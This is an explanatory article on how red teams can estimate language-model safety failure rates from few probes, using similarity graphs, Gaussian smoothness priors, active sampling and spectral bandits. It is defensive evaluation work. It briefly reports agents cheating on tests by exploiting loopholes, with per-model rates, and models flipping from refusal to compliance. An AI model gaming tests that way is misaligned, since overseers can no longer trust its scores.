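# Estimating Language Model Failure Rates from Few Probes with Graph-Smoothness Priors

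## What is a failure rate over a prompt space, and what can be learned without any prior?

A large language model is a program that generates text in reply to a written input, called a prompt. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as help with building a weapon, and the training works most of the time. Red teams attack a model on purpose to find the exceptions before malicious users do. They usually have thousands of prompts to try but only enough money for a small part of the testing. Graph-smoothness priors are a statistical tool for this situation. They build in the assumption that similar prompts fail at similar rates, so testing one prompt also provides weaker evidence about similar ones.

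Plain random testing needs no such assumption. Depending on what a team wants to know, it either works so well that a prior would add little or is hopeless on an ordinary budget.

### Prompts, probes and failure rates

The prompt pool is the set of N prompts under study, a sample of the far larger space of prompts that people could write. A probe is one response to one prompt, together with a verdict from a judge (a person or another model) on whether the response counts as a failure.

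Two probes of the same prompt can give different results because a language model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is. Each prompt i therefore has a failure rate p_i, the probability that a single response to it counts as a failure when the model, settings and judge are fixed. Each probe of prompt i is a Bernoulli draw, like the toss of a biased coin that lands on "failure" with probability p_i.

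Nobody can compute p_i exactly. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* that this would mean checking every possible output, and the number of outputs is the vocabulary size raised to the power of the response length. We can only estimate p_i by sampling responses to the prompt and counting the failures.

Fixing the judge matters because a model's measured failure rate can depend heavily on what counts as a failure. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, collected 100 responses to each of 90 prompts from two small open models, Google's Gemma 3N E4B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. If only harmful answers count, Gemma failed 5.4% of the time and GPT-OSS 1.3%. Also counting answers that dodge a harmful request without openly refusing it raises the rates to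 19.5% and 1.7%. Counting gibberish as well leaves Gemma at 19.5% but raises GPT-OSS to 7.8%. Depending on the definition, Gemma's failure rate is between 2.5 and 11 times that of GPT-OSS.

The coin-toss model also treats probes as independent, which Broadwater calls a practical approximation. Conditions on the provider's servers, for example, could make successive responses resemble each other, and the usual error bars would then be too narrow.

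### Three things a team might want

The first possible goal is to estimate the average failure rate, the mean of the p_i over the pool or over some stated distribution of prompts. A company deciding whether to release a model wants this number. Multiplying it by the expected number of queries gives the expected number of failures. For example, an average failure rate of 7.5% gives 7,500 expected failures in 100,000 queries.

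A different goal is a map, meaning an estimate of every p_i. With a map, a team can see which topics or phrasings the model often fails on and which only look weak because of one bad prompt.

Or the team may want a list of failing prompts to give to the people who will fix them. Making this list does not require an unbiased sample or good estimates for the prompts left off it. A team that searches for failures will normally get a sample in which failures are far too common to estimate the average failure rate.

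Computing the average also requires choosing how to weight the prompts. Software engineers call the distribution of inputs in actual use the operational profile, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to language models in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*. The same model can be reliable for one group of users and unreliable for another. A red team's pool deliberately contains many nasty requests, so its average doesn't predict the failure rate for ordinary users unless someone reweights the prompts. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also prefer to state reliability as the chance of completing a number of future tasks without failure, which makes the same failure rate look worse. At a 1% failure rate, 100 independent tasks all succeed only about 37% of the time.

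### The average is cheap

Suppose a team picks a prompt at random from the pool, probes it once, and repeats. The chance that any one of these probes fails is exactly the average failure rate, call it p, however unevenly the individual rates vary. The share of failures among n probes is therefore an unbiased estimate of p, with standard error

√( p(1 − p) / n ).

If the true average is 7.5% and the team uses 300 probes, the standard error is √(0.075 × 0.925 / 300), or about 1.5 percentage points, so a typical 95% interval runs from about 4.5% to 10.5%. The formula doesn't depend on the pool size N, so 300 probes are as informative about 5 million prompts as about 5,000. (If the team never draws the same prompt twice, the standard error is smaller for the smaller pool, by 3% at most.) Halving the standard error takes four times as many probes.

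It helps to spread the probes out. If a team draws m prompts and probes each k times, the variance of its estimate is

(variance of the p_i between prompts) / m + (average of p_i(1 − p_i)) / (mk).

Raising k shrinks only the second term. In the extreme case where 7.5% of prompts always fail and the rest never do, the second term is zero and repeating a prompt adds no information. The standard error is then 4.8 points for 30 prompts with ten probes each, against 1.5 for 300 prompts with one probe each. Broadwater's 9,000 responses per model give a very precise estimate of the average over those 90 prompts. But Gemma's 19.5% could still have a standard error of up to 4 points as an estimate for the wider set of prompts that the 90 came from.

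The standard error formula breaks down when a test turns up no failures at all, since it then gives an error of zero. The usual remedy is the Clopper-Pearson interval, which Nazeri and colleagues apply to the chance of a harmful response to a single prompt. Its upper end is the failure rate at which so few failures would have been a stroke of luck. With zero failures in n probes the calculation is short. A failure rate of p produces n clean probes with probability (1 − p)^n. Set this equal to 5% and solve:

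p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n.

The approximation is the "rule of three", and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Zero failures in 300 probes thus give a 95% upper bound of about 1%. (Nazeri and colleagues use the two-sided version, which allows 2.5% for bad luck and puts the bound at 1.2%.)

A bound on the average failure rate does not show how failures are distributed across prompts. In a pool of 5,000 prompts, a bound of 1% allows for about 50 prompts that fail every time, or 500 that fail one time in ten.

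How well 300 probes estimate a failure rate also depends on how safe the model is, and current models differ widely. For example, AI agents sometimes cheat by exploiting a loophole to get a good score without doing the job. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company launched in December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) lists Grok 4.7 at 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%. Models also differed widely in Gray Swan's November red-teaming contest, where people made 5.7 million attempts to break the competing models' safeguards. Overall, 2.8% of attempts succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.3% for the sturdiest model to 11.4% for the weakest. Participants adapted their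 attacks as they went, so these rates measure failure under determined attack rather than on prompts drawn at random from a pool.

Random sampling still works for the safest models, but it takes more probes as failures get rarer. At a true failure rate of 0.8%, 300 random probes yield between two and three failures on average, and about one time in eleven they yield none. Reducing the standard error to a fifth of the failure rate takes about 310 probes when the rate is 7.5% and about 3,100 when it is 0.8%.

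### The map and the list are not

For a map, the error formula applies to each prompt separately, and the sample size is the number of probes that prompt received. A prompt with a 2% failure rate, which is high enough to matter for a popular product, passes all five of five probes about 90% of the time. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of probes per prompt, along with the total responses needed to test 5,694 prompts, the size of the public safety benchmark AIR-Bench 2024.

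| Probes per prompt | Chance that a 2% prompt passes all of them | 95% upper bound on the rate after a clean run | Responses for 5,694 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 95% | 5,694 |
| 3 | 94% | 63% | 17,082 |
| 5 | 90% | 45% | 28,470 |
| 50 | 36% | 5.8% | 284,700 |
| 150 | 5% | 2.0% | 854,100 |

Five clean probes are compatible with a prompt that fails 45% of the time. A prompt that fails 2% of the time needs about 150 probes to have a 95% chance of failing at least once, and even then the estimate of its rate has a standard error of more than one percentage point. A hidden failure is a prompt that shows no failure in a few probes but at least one in a deeper test. Researchers have looked for hidden failures on AIR-Bench.

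Several recent studies have measured how much a test misses when it samples each prompt only a few times. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) ran harmful prompts under different random seeds and temperatures and found that models often switch between refusing and complying. The average flip rate was 7.8% at temperature zero and 19.4% at temperature 1.0. Classifying prompts from a single response got 7.6% of them wrong, and Larsen recommends at least three responses per prompt, which gave 95% agreement. This is sensible for deciding whether a prompt is mostly safe or mostly unsafe, but a prompt that fails 2% of the time still passes all three probes 94% of the time.

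Broadwater's method, Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing, stresses a model mainly by raising the temperature setting, and also by repeating each prompt many times. The name comes from reliability engineering, where testers expose electronics to heat and vibration so that weak parts fail sooner. A calibration round on Gemma found average failure rates of 5.5% at temperature zero, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0. A companion paper, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026), reports a check that each combination of prompt and temperature had 100 separate samples, so that copies of one reply could not be counted as repeated evidence.

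The main round covered GPT-4o, Qwen 2.5 7B and the two models above. Broadwater tested each on the same 90 prompts, drawn from 18 risk categories of AIR-Bench. The shallow version used three responses per prompt at temperature zero. The deep version used 100 at temperature zero, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. GPT-OSS's failure rate fell from about 8% at temperature zero to about 3% at 0.8, while the other three models' rates barely changed.

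In the shallow test, Gemma and GPT-OSS scored nearly the same, 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1. The deep test gave failure rates of 19.5% and 7.8%. Broadwater concludes that shallow testing conceals real differences between models, but depth cannot fully explain the discrepancy between the tests, because three responses per prompt estimate the same average as a hundred, only with more noise. Under the benchmark's own scoring (half a point for dodging, none for harm), the labels from the deep test imply that Gemma should have scored about 0.88. Chance variation in 270 responses accounts for less than 0.02 of the difference between that and 0.978. Something else must have differed between the two tests, perhaps the way they combined several responses into one score.

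The evidence is better for a narrower point about the map. For all four models, the share of prompts with no observed failure was lower in the deep test than in the shallow one, as the table predicts. Broadwater also found that estimates stabilize after roughly 20 to 50 samples per prompt. That is plenty for a prompt that fails 20% of the time, but a prompt that fails 2% of the time still has a 36% chance of showing no failures after 50 samples.

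Listing the failing prompts is hard for a different reason, because without some clue about where to look, a team finds them only in proportion to how much of the pool it has probed. In the earlier example, 50 prompts in a pool of 5,000 always fail. One probe is enough to expose each of them, so repeated probing isn't needed, but 300 random probes will hit only three on average. Finding half of them takes about 2,500 probes.

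### What a probe costs

Collecting 854,100 responses can be practical when the models are small and the answers short. Broadwater puts the cost of testing 225 prompts, including the automated judge, at about $0.06 per model with three samples per prompt and $0.95 with fifty. At the fifty-sample rate, the full map of AIR-Bench, with 150 probes per prompt, would cost around $72, and a team in that position should probably collect the full map.

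Agents cost more to test, because one probe may be a long chain of steps in which the model browses, writes code and calls other programs. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the cost of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents, at about $40,000 for 21,730 runs, or $1.84 per run. Running everything eight times would cost roughly $320,000, and 854,100 runs at the same price would cost about $1.6 million. This helps to explain why deep tests of agents are rare. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes Gray Swan's cheating test, which has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Averaged over scenarios, the results can separate a model that cheats 0.8% of the time from one that cheats 62.8% of the time. For any single variant, they are only as precise as the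 five-probe row of the table shows.

Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has dropped about 13-fold a year since 2023. But a red team gets only part of the benefit, because it mostly has to test the newest model at that model's price.

Human time falls more slowly, if at all. 林 (2026), in *導入生成式AI別只看算力成本 評估模型耗費人力才是預算大頭*, reports on non-profit organisations that evaluated their own AI tools. One of them, Girl Effect, paid $80 in model fees for a comparison test and spent 28 person-months setting up and running the evaluation. Much of that time is fixed, so using fewer probes would not reduce it. Fewer probes would reduce the time spent judging responses, at least where people do the judging. At one minute per response, 854,100 verdicts would keep one person busy for about seven working years.

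### Letting one probe inform another

In the arithmetic above, probing one prompt gives no information about the failure rate of any other. Two slightly different wordings of a request for the same forbidden recipe count as unrelated, so the team probes each of them 150 times, which seems wasteful.

To do better, a team first needs a way to measure how similar prompts are. It can use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts, produced by software trained to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. From these the team can build a similarity graph, with a node for each prompt and a link between any two prompts whose embeddings are close. Closer pairs get more weight. The smoothness assumption is that linked prompts have similar failure rates. If it holds, five probes on each of 20 linked prompts are almost as informative as 100 probes of any one of them, so they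 have a good chance of revealing a 2% failure rate that five probes would probably miss. But if one prompt always fails and its 19 neighbours never do, pooling the results gives an estimated failure rate of 5% for all 20.

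## How does a similarity graph turn a few probes into an estimate for every prompt?

Pooling 20 linked prompts assumes that they all have the same failure rate. A smoothness prior assumes only that linked prompts probably have similar rates, so enough probes of one prompt can override the estimate from its neighbours. The mathematics comes from semi-supervised learning, which learns from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. *Semi-Supervised Learning Using Gaussian Fields and Harmonic Functions* (Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty, 2003) used it to classify handwritten digits and text documents when only a small fraction had labels. A red team likewise has labels for only a few of its prompts, but its labels are noisier because each comes from a probe.

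### Building the graph

The first step is to compute an embedding for every prompt. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, used OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large to turn each of the 5,694 AIR-Bench prompts into a vector of 1,024 numbers. They embedded only the prompt text, without the benchmark's category labels, and rescaled every vector to length one. The squared distance between two such vectors is 2(1 − c), where c is their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

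Each prompt then gets an edge to its k nearest neighbours. Being a nearest neighbour isn't always mutual, so *Semi-Supervised Learning with Graphs* (Zhu, 2005) joins two nodes when either is among the other's k nearest. Broadwater and Broadwater use a neighbourhood size of 20 in one of their ranking rules. With k = 20, the AIR-Bench graph would have at most 113,880 edges among 16.2 million possible pairs.

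A common formula for the weight of the edge between prompts i and j, with embeddings x_i and x_j, is

w_ij = exp( −‖x_i − x_j‖² / α² ),

where α controls how fast the weight falls with distance. If α² is 0.2, a pair with cosine similarity 0.9 gets a weight of 0.37 and a pair with similarity 0.6 gets 0.02.

The edge weights form an N-by-N matrix W, with a zero wherever two prompts have no edge. A prompt's degree is the sum of its edge weights, and the matrix D has the degrees on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The graph Laplacian is L = D − W.

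### The smoothness energy

Let f be a list of N candidate failure rates, one for each prompt. Its smoothness energy is

f^T L f = sum over edges of w_ij (f_i − f_j)².

The two sides are equal because multiplying out the square for one edge gives w_ij f_i² + w_ij f_j² − 2 w_ij f_i f_j. The f_i² terms from all the edges at prompt i add up to its degree times f_i², which is D's contribution, and the cross terms come from −W. The energy is zero if all the rates are equal. Because the differences are squared, one jump of 0.6 between neighbours adds as much energy as nine jumps of 0.2 on edges of the same weight.

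Take four prompts A, B, C and D in a chain, with edges A–B, B–C and C–D of weight one. Suppose a team has tested the end prompts so heavily that it knows their rates, 0 for A and 0.6 for D, and has never tested B or C. If b and c are the unknown rates, the energy is

b² + (c − b)² + (0.6 − c)².

Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives 2b = c, and doing the same for c gives 2c = b + 0.6. The solution is b = 0.2 and c = 0.4, with an energy of 3 × 0.2² = 0.12. If both middle prompts were left at zero, the whole 0.6 difference would fall on the last edge, and the energy would be three times as high, at 0.6² = 0.36.

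In the smoothest completion, each untested prompt's rate is the average of its neighbours' rates. Zhu and colleagues show that this holds on any connected graph, with heavier edges counting for more. They also describe the solution as a random walk that starts at an untested prompt and steps to random neighbours, choosing edges in proportion to their weight, until it reaches a tested prompt. The estimate is the average rate of the tested prompts where many such walks stop. From B, the walk reaches D before A one time in three, so B's estimate is a third of 0.6, or 0.2.

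### From an energy to error bars

The smoothest completion is a single best guess, with no indication of how wrong it might be. To get error bars, Zhu and colleagues turn the energy into a probability distribution in which smoother lists of rates are more probable. A version suited to failure rates is the Gaussian prior

f ~ Normal( m, s² (L + εI)^(−1) ).

Here m is a guess at the average failure rate, s is the prior scale (larger values allow bigger differences between neighbours), I is the identity matrix and ε is a small positive number. The inverse of a covariance matrix is called the precision matrix, so the precision here is (L + εI)/s². Written out, the prior density is proportional to

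exp( −[ f^T L f + ε × sum of (f_i − m)² ] / 2s² ).

The ε term is there because L has no inverse. Adding the same constant to every rate leaves the energy unchanged, so the energy alone does not determine the overall level. Zhu therefore adds a small multiple of the identity, which pulls every rate weakly towards m.

Now suppose the team probes prompt i a total of n_i times and observes a share y_i of failures. The simplest noise model treats each probe as the true rate plus Gaussian noise with variance σ². The results then multiply the prior density by

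exp( −sum of n_i (y_i − f_i)² / 2σ² ).

Both exponents are quadratic in f, so their product is another Gaussian. Let M be the diagonal matrix of the probe counts n_i. Collecting the quadratic terms gives the posterior covariance, and finding the peak gives the posterior mean:

V = [ (L + εI)/s² + M/σ² ]^(−1)

f̂ = m + V M (y − m)/σ².

The diagonal entries of V are the posterior variances of the individual prompts. Prompts with no probes have n_i = 0, so their y_i drops out.

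The formula for the mean is easier to understand one prompt at a time. Setting the derivative with respect to f_i to zero, and writing r for σ²/s², gives

f̂_i = [ sum of w_ij f̂_j + ε m + (n_i / r) y_i ] / [ degree of i + ε + n_i / r ].

Each prompt's estimate is a weighted average of its neighbours' estimates, the overall guess m and its own probe results. The ratio r is the number of direct probes that count as much as one neighbour joined by an edge of weight one.

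In the chain, with the end rates known exactly and ε small enough to ignore, the precision matrix for B and C is the middle block of L divided by s². The block's rows are (2, −1) and (−1, 2). Its inverse has 2/3 on the diagonal and 1/3 off it, so each middle prompt has a posterior variance of 2/3 s². Treating each edge as a source of error gives the same result. A, one edge from B, would alone determine B's rate with variance s², and D, two edges away, would alone determine it with variance 2s². Combining these as independent measurements gives a variance of s²/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3 s². Electrical resistances in parallel combine by the same rule, and Zhu and colleagues point out that the whole graph behaves like a circuit, with failure rates as voltages.

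Real tests give only noisy measurements of the end prompts. Suppose the team probes each end ten times and sees no failures at A and six at D. With σ² = 0.2 and s = 0.2, the exchange rate r is 5. The four estimates, from A to D, become 0.075, 0.225, 0.375 and 0.525, so the estimates at the ends move towards each other. The variance at each middle prompt rises from 0.67s² to 0.94s². At each end it is 0.44s², slightly below the 0.50s² that ten probes would give without the graph.

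Since every set of values under this prior is jointly Gaussian, the model is a Gaussian process on the prompt pool. Its kernel, the function that gives the covariance between any two prompts, is s²(L + εI)^(−1). Zhu, Lafferty and Ghahramani set out this connection in *Semi-supervised learning*. The standard Gaussian process formulas therefore give the same answers as the ones above. They need less computation when the team has tested few prompts and already has the kernel, because the matrix to invert has only one row per tested prompt. The matrix in the formulas that use L has a row for every prompt in the pool, but nearly all its entries are zero, which software can exploit.

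### The error bars ignore the results

The formula for V contains the graph, the settings and the probe counts, but not y. Once the team has fixed the settings, the posterior variance therefore depends on which prompts it probed and how often, not on the results. The middle prompts would still have a variance of 2/3 s² if both ends of the chain had rates of 0, or if one had a rate of 0 and the other 1. Probing different prompts would change the variance. If the team had measured A and B exactly, C would have a variance of s² and D would have a variance of 2s².

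This approach lets a team plan its tests in advance. *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for testing generative models with Gaussian processes, picks each new prompt by how much it would reduce the variance of the estimated average. That choice doesn't depend on earlier results, so the team can select a whole batch and run it in parallel.

The drawback is that surprising results don't widen the error bars. Suppose two closely linked prompts each get a hundred probes, and the model always fails on one and never on the other. This is strong evidence against smoothness, at least in that part of the graph. But an untested prompt next to them gets the same error bar as if their results had matched.

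Estimating the prior scale s from the data restores some sensitivity to the results. In the chain, the difference between the ends has a prior variance of 3s², so a difference of 0.6 is most probable when s² = 0.36/3 = 0.12. A difference of 0.06 would give an estimate of s² a hundred times smaller. One comparison is too little evidence to set s, and a single s for the whole graph still can't represent a pool that is smooth in some places and jagged in others.

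### Smooth and rough patterns

The eigenvectors of L give another way to understand the prior. They are N patterns of values on the graph, and any list of failure rates is a weighted sum of them. When a pattern is scaled to length one, its eigenvalue equals its smoothness energy, so sorting by eigenvalue orders the patterns from smooth to rough. In a connected graph, the first pattern is constant, with eigenvalue zero. The next few typically vary slowly across large regions, and the last ones flip sign between neighbours.

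The chain has four patterns:

- (0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50), eigenvalue 0
- (0.65, 0.27, −0.27, −0.65), eigenvalue 0.59
- (0.50, −0.50, −0.50, 0.50), eigenvalue 2
- (0.27, −0.65, 0.65, −0.27), eigenvalue 3.41

The smoothest completion, (0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6), is almost entirely a mixture of the first two patterns, with the second accounting for 99.5% of its variation around the average. If instead only B fails, with rates (0, 0.6, 0, 0), the roughest pattern accounts for 57% of the variation and the energy is 0.72.

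Under the prior, the weight on a pattern with eigenvalue λ has variance s²/(λ + ε), so rough patterns start with weights near zero and need more data to appear in the estimate. If the team probes every prompt n times, the posterior keeps a fraction 1/(1 + r(λ + ε)/n) of each pattern in the results and removes the rest, which includes noise and may include real variation in failure rates. With r = 5, five probes per prompt and a negligible ε, it keeps 63% of the second pattern in the chain, 33% of the third and 23% of the fourth.

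If a few smooth patterns describe the failure rates well, a team has only a few numbers to estimate. In *Spectral Bandits for Smooth Graph Functions*, a study of film recommendation, Valko, Munos and colleagues (2014) report that dozens of such patterns (eigenvectors) can often approximate a smooth function on a much larger graph. Their "effective dimension" summarises how many eigenvectors matter at a given budget.

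The formula s²/(λ + ε) is only one way to penalise roughness. Smola and Kondor (2003), in *Kernels and Regularization on Graphs*, showed that a whole class of positive, decreasing functions of the eigenvalues gives valid kernels. One of them is the diffusion kernel, which Kondor and Lafferty (2002), in *Diffusion Kernels on Graphs and Other Discrete Input Spaces*, had derived from the equation for the spread of heat. Borovitskiy, Mostowsky and colleagues (2020), in *Matérn Gaussian Processes on Graphs*, connected the two with a family that has covariance

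(2ν/κ² + L)^(−ν),

up to a scale factor. The setting κ determines how far information spreads and ν how strongly the prior penalises rough patterns. With ν = 1 this is the prior used above, with ε = 2/κ². As ν grows, the suitably scaled kernel approaches the diffusion kernel. The table gives the prior variance of each pattern in the chain relative to the constant one, for κ² = 4.

| Pattern in the chain | Eigenvalue | ν = 1 | ν = 2 | Diffusion kernel |
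|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One sign change | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Two sign changes | 2 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.018 |
| Three sign changes | 3.41 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.001 |

The diffusion kernel nearly rules out sharp differences between neighbouring prompts. For failure rates, ν = 1 seems the safer default because it keeps the rough patterns needed to represent a prompt that fails when its neighbours don't.

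### Why not put the kernel on the embeddings?

A team could also define the covariance between two prompts directly from their embeddings, without a graph, for example as a function that decreases with distance. Huang and colleagues do this with a Matérn kernel in the versions of ProEval that use prompt text. Matérn kernels are a standard family, which Borovitskiy and colleagues adapted to graphs.

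Zhu explains that the main difference is in how the covariance between two prompts is determined. In a typical embedding kernel it depends only on those two prompts, while in the graph kernel it depends on every edge in the graph, so untested prompts affect the estimates just by being in the pool. In the chain with ε = 0.1, A and D have a prior correlation of about 0.6, although they share no edge. Deleting B and C would reduce that correlation to zero, but under an embedding kernel the correlation between A and D would be unchanged.

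This helps when similarity is reliable at short range but not at long range. In Zhu's example of newsgroup messages, the first and last messages in a discussion may have few words in common, but people quote the messages they reply to, so a path of close neighbours connects them. Successive rewordings of a harmful request could form a similar path. But a path can also drift from one subject to another and link prompts that have little to do with each other.

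The embedding kernel is more convenient when new prompts arrive, because it immediately gives their covariance with every tested prompt, while the graph needs a new node and a new calculation. Zhu avoids this by giving a new item the label of its nearest neighbour in the graph, which is reasonable if the pool is large.

The two approaches are closely related. Borovitskiy and colleagues explain that, under suitable conditions, the graph kernel converges to a Matérn kernel on a curved surface as the nodes fill that surface more densely. Distance is then measured along the surface where the data lie instead of straight through the surrounding space. *Transductive Kernels for Gaussian Processes on Graphs* (2022) combines both kinds of information by deriving a single kernel from the graph and the features of its nodes.

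### Choosing the settings

Small values of k are a good starting point. Zhu found that weighted graphs with a small k tended to work well and that connecting every pair worked worse, probably because it added misleading edges between dissimilar items. If k is too small, though, the graph can split into separate pieces. Probes in one piece then don't affect the estimates in another, and every prompt in a piece with no probes gets the estimate m.

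Changing k also changes the strength of the prior. With r = 5, a prompt with 20 edges of weight one needs 100 direct probes before its own results count as much as its neighbours' do. A prompt with five such edges needs 25. A team that raises k should therefore also raise s or rescale the weights.

The prior is also stronger at some prompts than at others. In the chain with ε = 0.1, the prior variance is 3.3 s² at the ends and 2.8 s² in the middle. Borovitskiy and colleagues show that the hub of a star-shaped graph has a much lower prior variance than the points around it, and that in general the variance depends on the whole graph, not just on a node's degree. So the prior can assign less uncertainty to a prompt's failure rate just because the pool contains many rewordings of that prompt. A common alternative is the normalised Laplacian, D^(−1/2) L D^(−1/2), which adjusts for differences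 in degree. Borovitskiy and colleagues say the choice depends on the application. The normalised version is awkward for failure rates because giving every prompt the same rate no longer has zero energy if prompts differ in degree.

A smaller ε lets a probe's result influence estimates farther away in the graph. Along a long chain with one known rate, the difference between the estimate and m shrinks by about 27% per edge if ε is 0.1 and by about 10% if ε is 0.01. After ten edges, about 4% of the difference remains with ε at 0.1 and about 37% with ε at 0.01.

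A team can choose the settings that make its observed results most probable, rather than guess them. This method is called evidence maximisation. Zhu used it on handwritten digits, tuning a distance scale for each of 64 pixels from 50 labelled images. Accuracy rose from 97.3% to 98.2% at telling 1s from 2s, and from 73.7% to 75.6% at telling 7s from 9s. Even these small gains required a second prior to keep the 64 scales near their starting values. A red team testing a safe model may have only a few failures to use for tuning. Huang and colleagues instead fit the settings to earlier test results from other models, which works only if those models fail in similar ways to the new one.

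No choice of settings guarantees that the graph is relevant to failures. Zhu and colleagues warned against fully trusting the graph, because the weights are often poorly estimated and may not reflect the distinction that matters.

### Gaussian or Bernoulli noise?

A probe returns failure or no failure, so Gaussian noise is an approximation. The variance of a single probe is p(1 − p), which is 0.0099 for a prompt that fails 1% of the time and 0.25 for one that fails half the time, but the Gaussian model uses the same σ² for both. A natural choice for σ² is m(1 − m), where m is the average failure rate. If m is 7.5%, σ² is about 0.07, which is about seven times the true variance for the safer prompt and less than a third of it for the riskier one.

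The Gaussian model can also produce error bars that include impossible failure rates. In the chain with exact end rates and s = 0.3, the 95% interval for B runs from −0.28 to 0.68. The estimates themselves stay between 0 and 1 under the ν = 1 prior, because they are weighted averages of the observed shares and m. *When Is a Graph a Covariance?* (Richardson, 2026) proves that, for the same reason, a higher result at one prompt never lowers the estimate at another. Embedding kernels guarantee neither property.

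A Bernoulli model treats each probe as a random outcome that is a failure with probability p. It places the smoothness prior on a hidden score for each prompt, usually the log-odds log(p/(1 − p)), and converts the scores into probabilities between 0 and 1. This changes which failure rates count as similar. The difference between 0.1% and 1% is much smaller than the difference between 40% and 60% in probability, but almost three times as large in log-odds. Log-odds are probably better for a model that rarely fails, since a tenfold difference in risk matters even when both risks are small.

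Results then affect the error bars too. For example, a single prompt with no neighbours might have a beta prior (the usual choice for an unknown probability) with a mean of 1% and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. One failure raises the mean to 10% and the standard deviation to almost 9 points. With Gaussian noise and fixed settings, the standard deviation could only have gone down.

The posterior has no exact formula under the Bernoulli model, so Zhu uses the Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian around the posterior's peak. Huang and colleagues chose Gaussian noise for ProEval because it gives exact formulas for the posterior of the average failure rate and for fitting the prior to earlier results. They argue that the errors from approximating a Bernoulli model could cancel out the benefit of describing the data correctly.

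Huang and colleagues also tried the alternative, a Gaussian process classifier with the Laplace approximation. They used 1% of each benchmark to estimate how often Gemini 2.5 Flash answers wrongly. The classifier's estimate was off by 16.5 percentage points on StrategyQA, a set of reasoning questions, and by 5.2 points on SVAMP, a set of maths problems. Random sampling was off by 6.2 and 6.5 points, and ProEval's Gaussian model with tuned embeddings by 2.2 and 1.7. The classifier did worse than the Gaussian model on both benchmarks, but they are the only two reported, and Huang and colleagues say the classifier needs more investigation. They also measured only the error in the average failure rate, where mistakes on individual prompts can cancel out. The classifier's Bernoulli model may still be worth the extra work for mapping rare failures, where the Gaussian model's constant noise level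 and negative failure rates cause the most trouble.

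## Which prompts should be probed, and how many probes are enough?

With a smoothness prior, probing a prompt in the middle of a large group of similar requests gives evidence about the whole group, so it is more informative than probing an unusual prompt, which gives evidence mainly about that prompt. The best prompts to probe depend on whether the team wants the average failure rate, a map of where failures occur, or a list of failures.

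### Choosing probes for the average and the map

Suppose a team has the posterior covariance matrix V and is considering one more probe, of prompt j. After that probe the covariance will be

V − V_j V_j^T / (σ² + V_jj),

where V_j is column j of V, which holds the covariances between prompt j and every prompt in the pool. Since results don't affect the covariance, the team can compare all the candidates before running any of them.

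The variance of the estimated average is the sum of all the entries of V, divided by N². To reduce it as much as possible, the team should probe the prompt j with the largest value of

( sum over i of V_ij )² / (σ² + V_jj).

If some prompts count for more in the average, each V_ij gets multiplied by the weight of prompt i. For a map, the quantity to reduce is the sum of the individual variances (the trace of V), and the best next probe has the largest value of

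( sum over i of V_ij² ) / (σ² + V_jj).

Ma, Garnett and Schneider (2012) study both criteria in *Submodularity in Batch Active Learning and Survey Problems on Gaussian Random Fields*. They prove that, for the map criterion, picking the best next probe at each step achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest possible reduction in variance. This method doesn't always give the best set of probes.

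The two criteria can lead to quite different tests. For example, a pool might have one group of 900 prompts and an unrelated group of 100, with the same failure rate for every prompt within a group. With n probes, the variance of a group's estimated rate is about σ²/n. The best split of probes is then proportional to group size for the average, and to the square root of group size for the map. A team could also split the probes evenly to make its least certain estimate as good as possible. The table shows the results for 120 probes, with σ² = 0.07.

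| What the team minimises | Probes of the 900 | Probes of the 100 | Standard error of the average | Standard error for the small group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the average | 108 | 12 | 2.4 points | 7.6 points |
| Total variance of the map | 90 | 30 | 2.6 points | 4.8 points |
| Largest single variance | 60 | 60 | 3.1 points | 3.4 points |

The map split looks like a good compromise here, since it costs the average very little.

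*Dirichlet Active Learning* (2023) makes these calculations practical on large graphs by approximating both criteria with only the 50 smoothest eigenvectors of the Laplacian. In the paper's classification tests, the average criterion did relatively worse on the larger datasets, possibly because of this approximation, which didn't seem to hurt the map criterion.

### Spectral bandits

A team that wants failing prompts should also use its results so far, because one failure is a clue to where others might be. This makes the task a bandit problem, a sequence of choices in which each choice reveals only its own noisy outcome. Valko and colleagues introduced spectral bandits, in which the expected payoffs are smooth on a known graph, and Kocák, Munos and colleagues improved the theory in *Spectral bandits* (2020). Both papers are about recommending films. For a red team, the payoff of a probe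 would be 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, so a prompt's expected payoff is its failure rate.

The method writes the failure rates as a weighted sum of the eigenvectors of L, with weights α_1 to α_N. Let λ_i be the eigenvalue of pattern i plus the small constant ε. After each probe, the algorithm chooses the weights that minimise

sum over probes of (result − predicted rate)² + sum over i of λ_i α_i².

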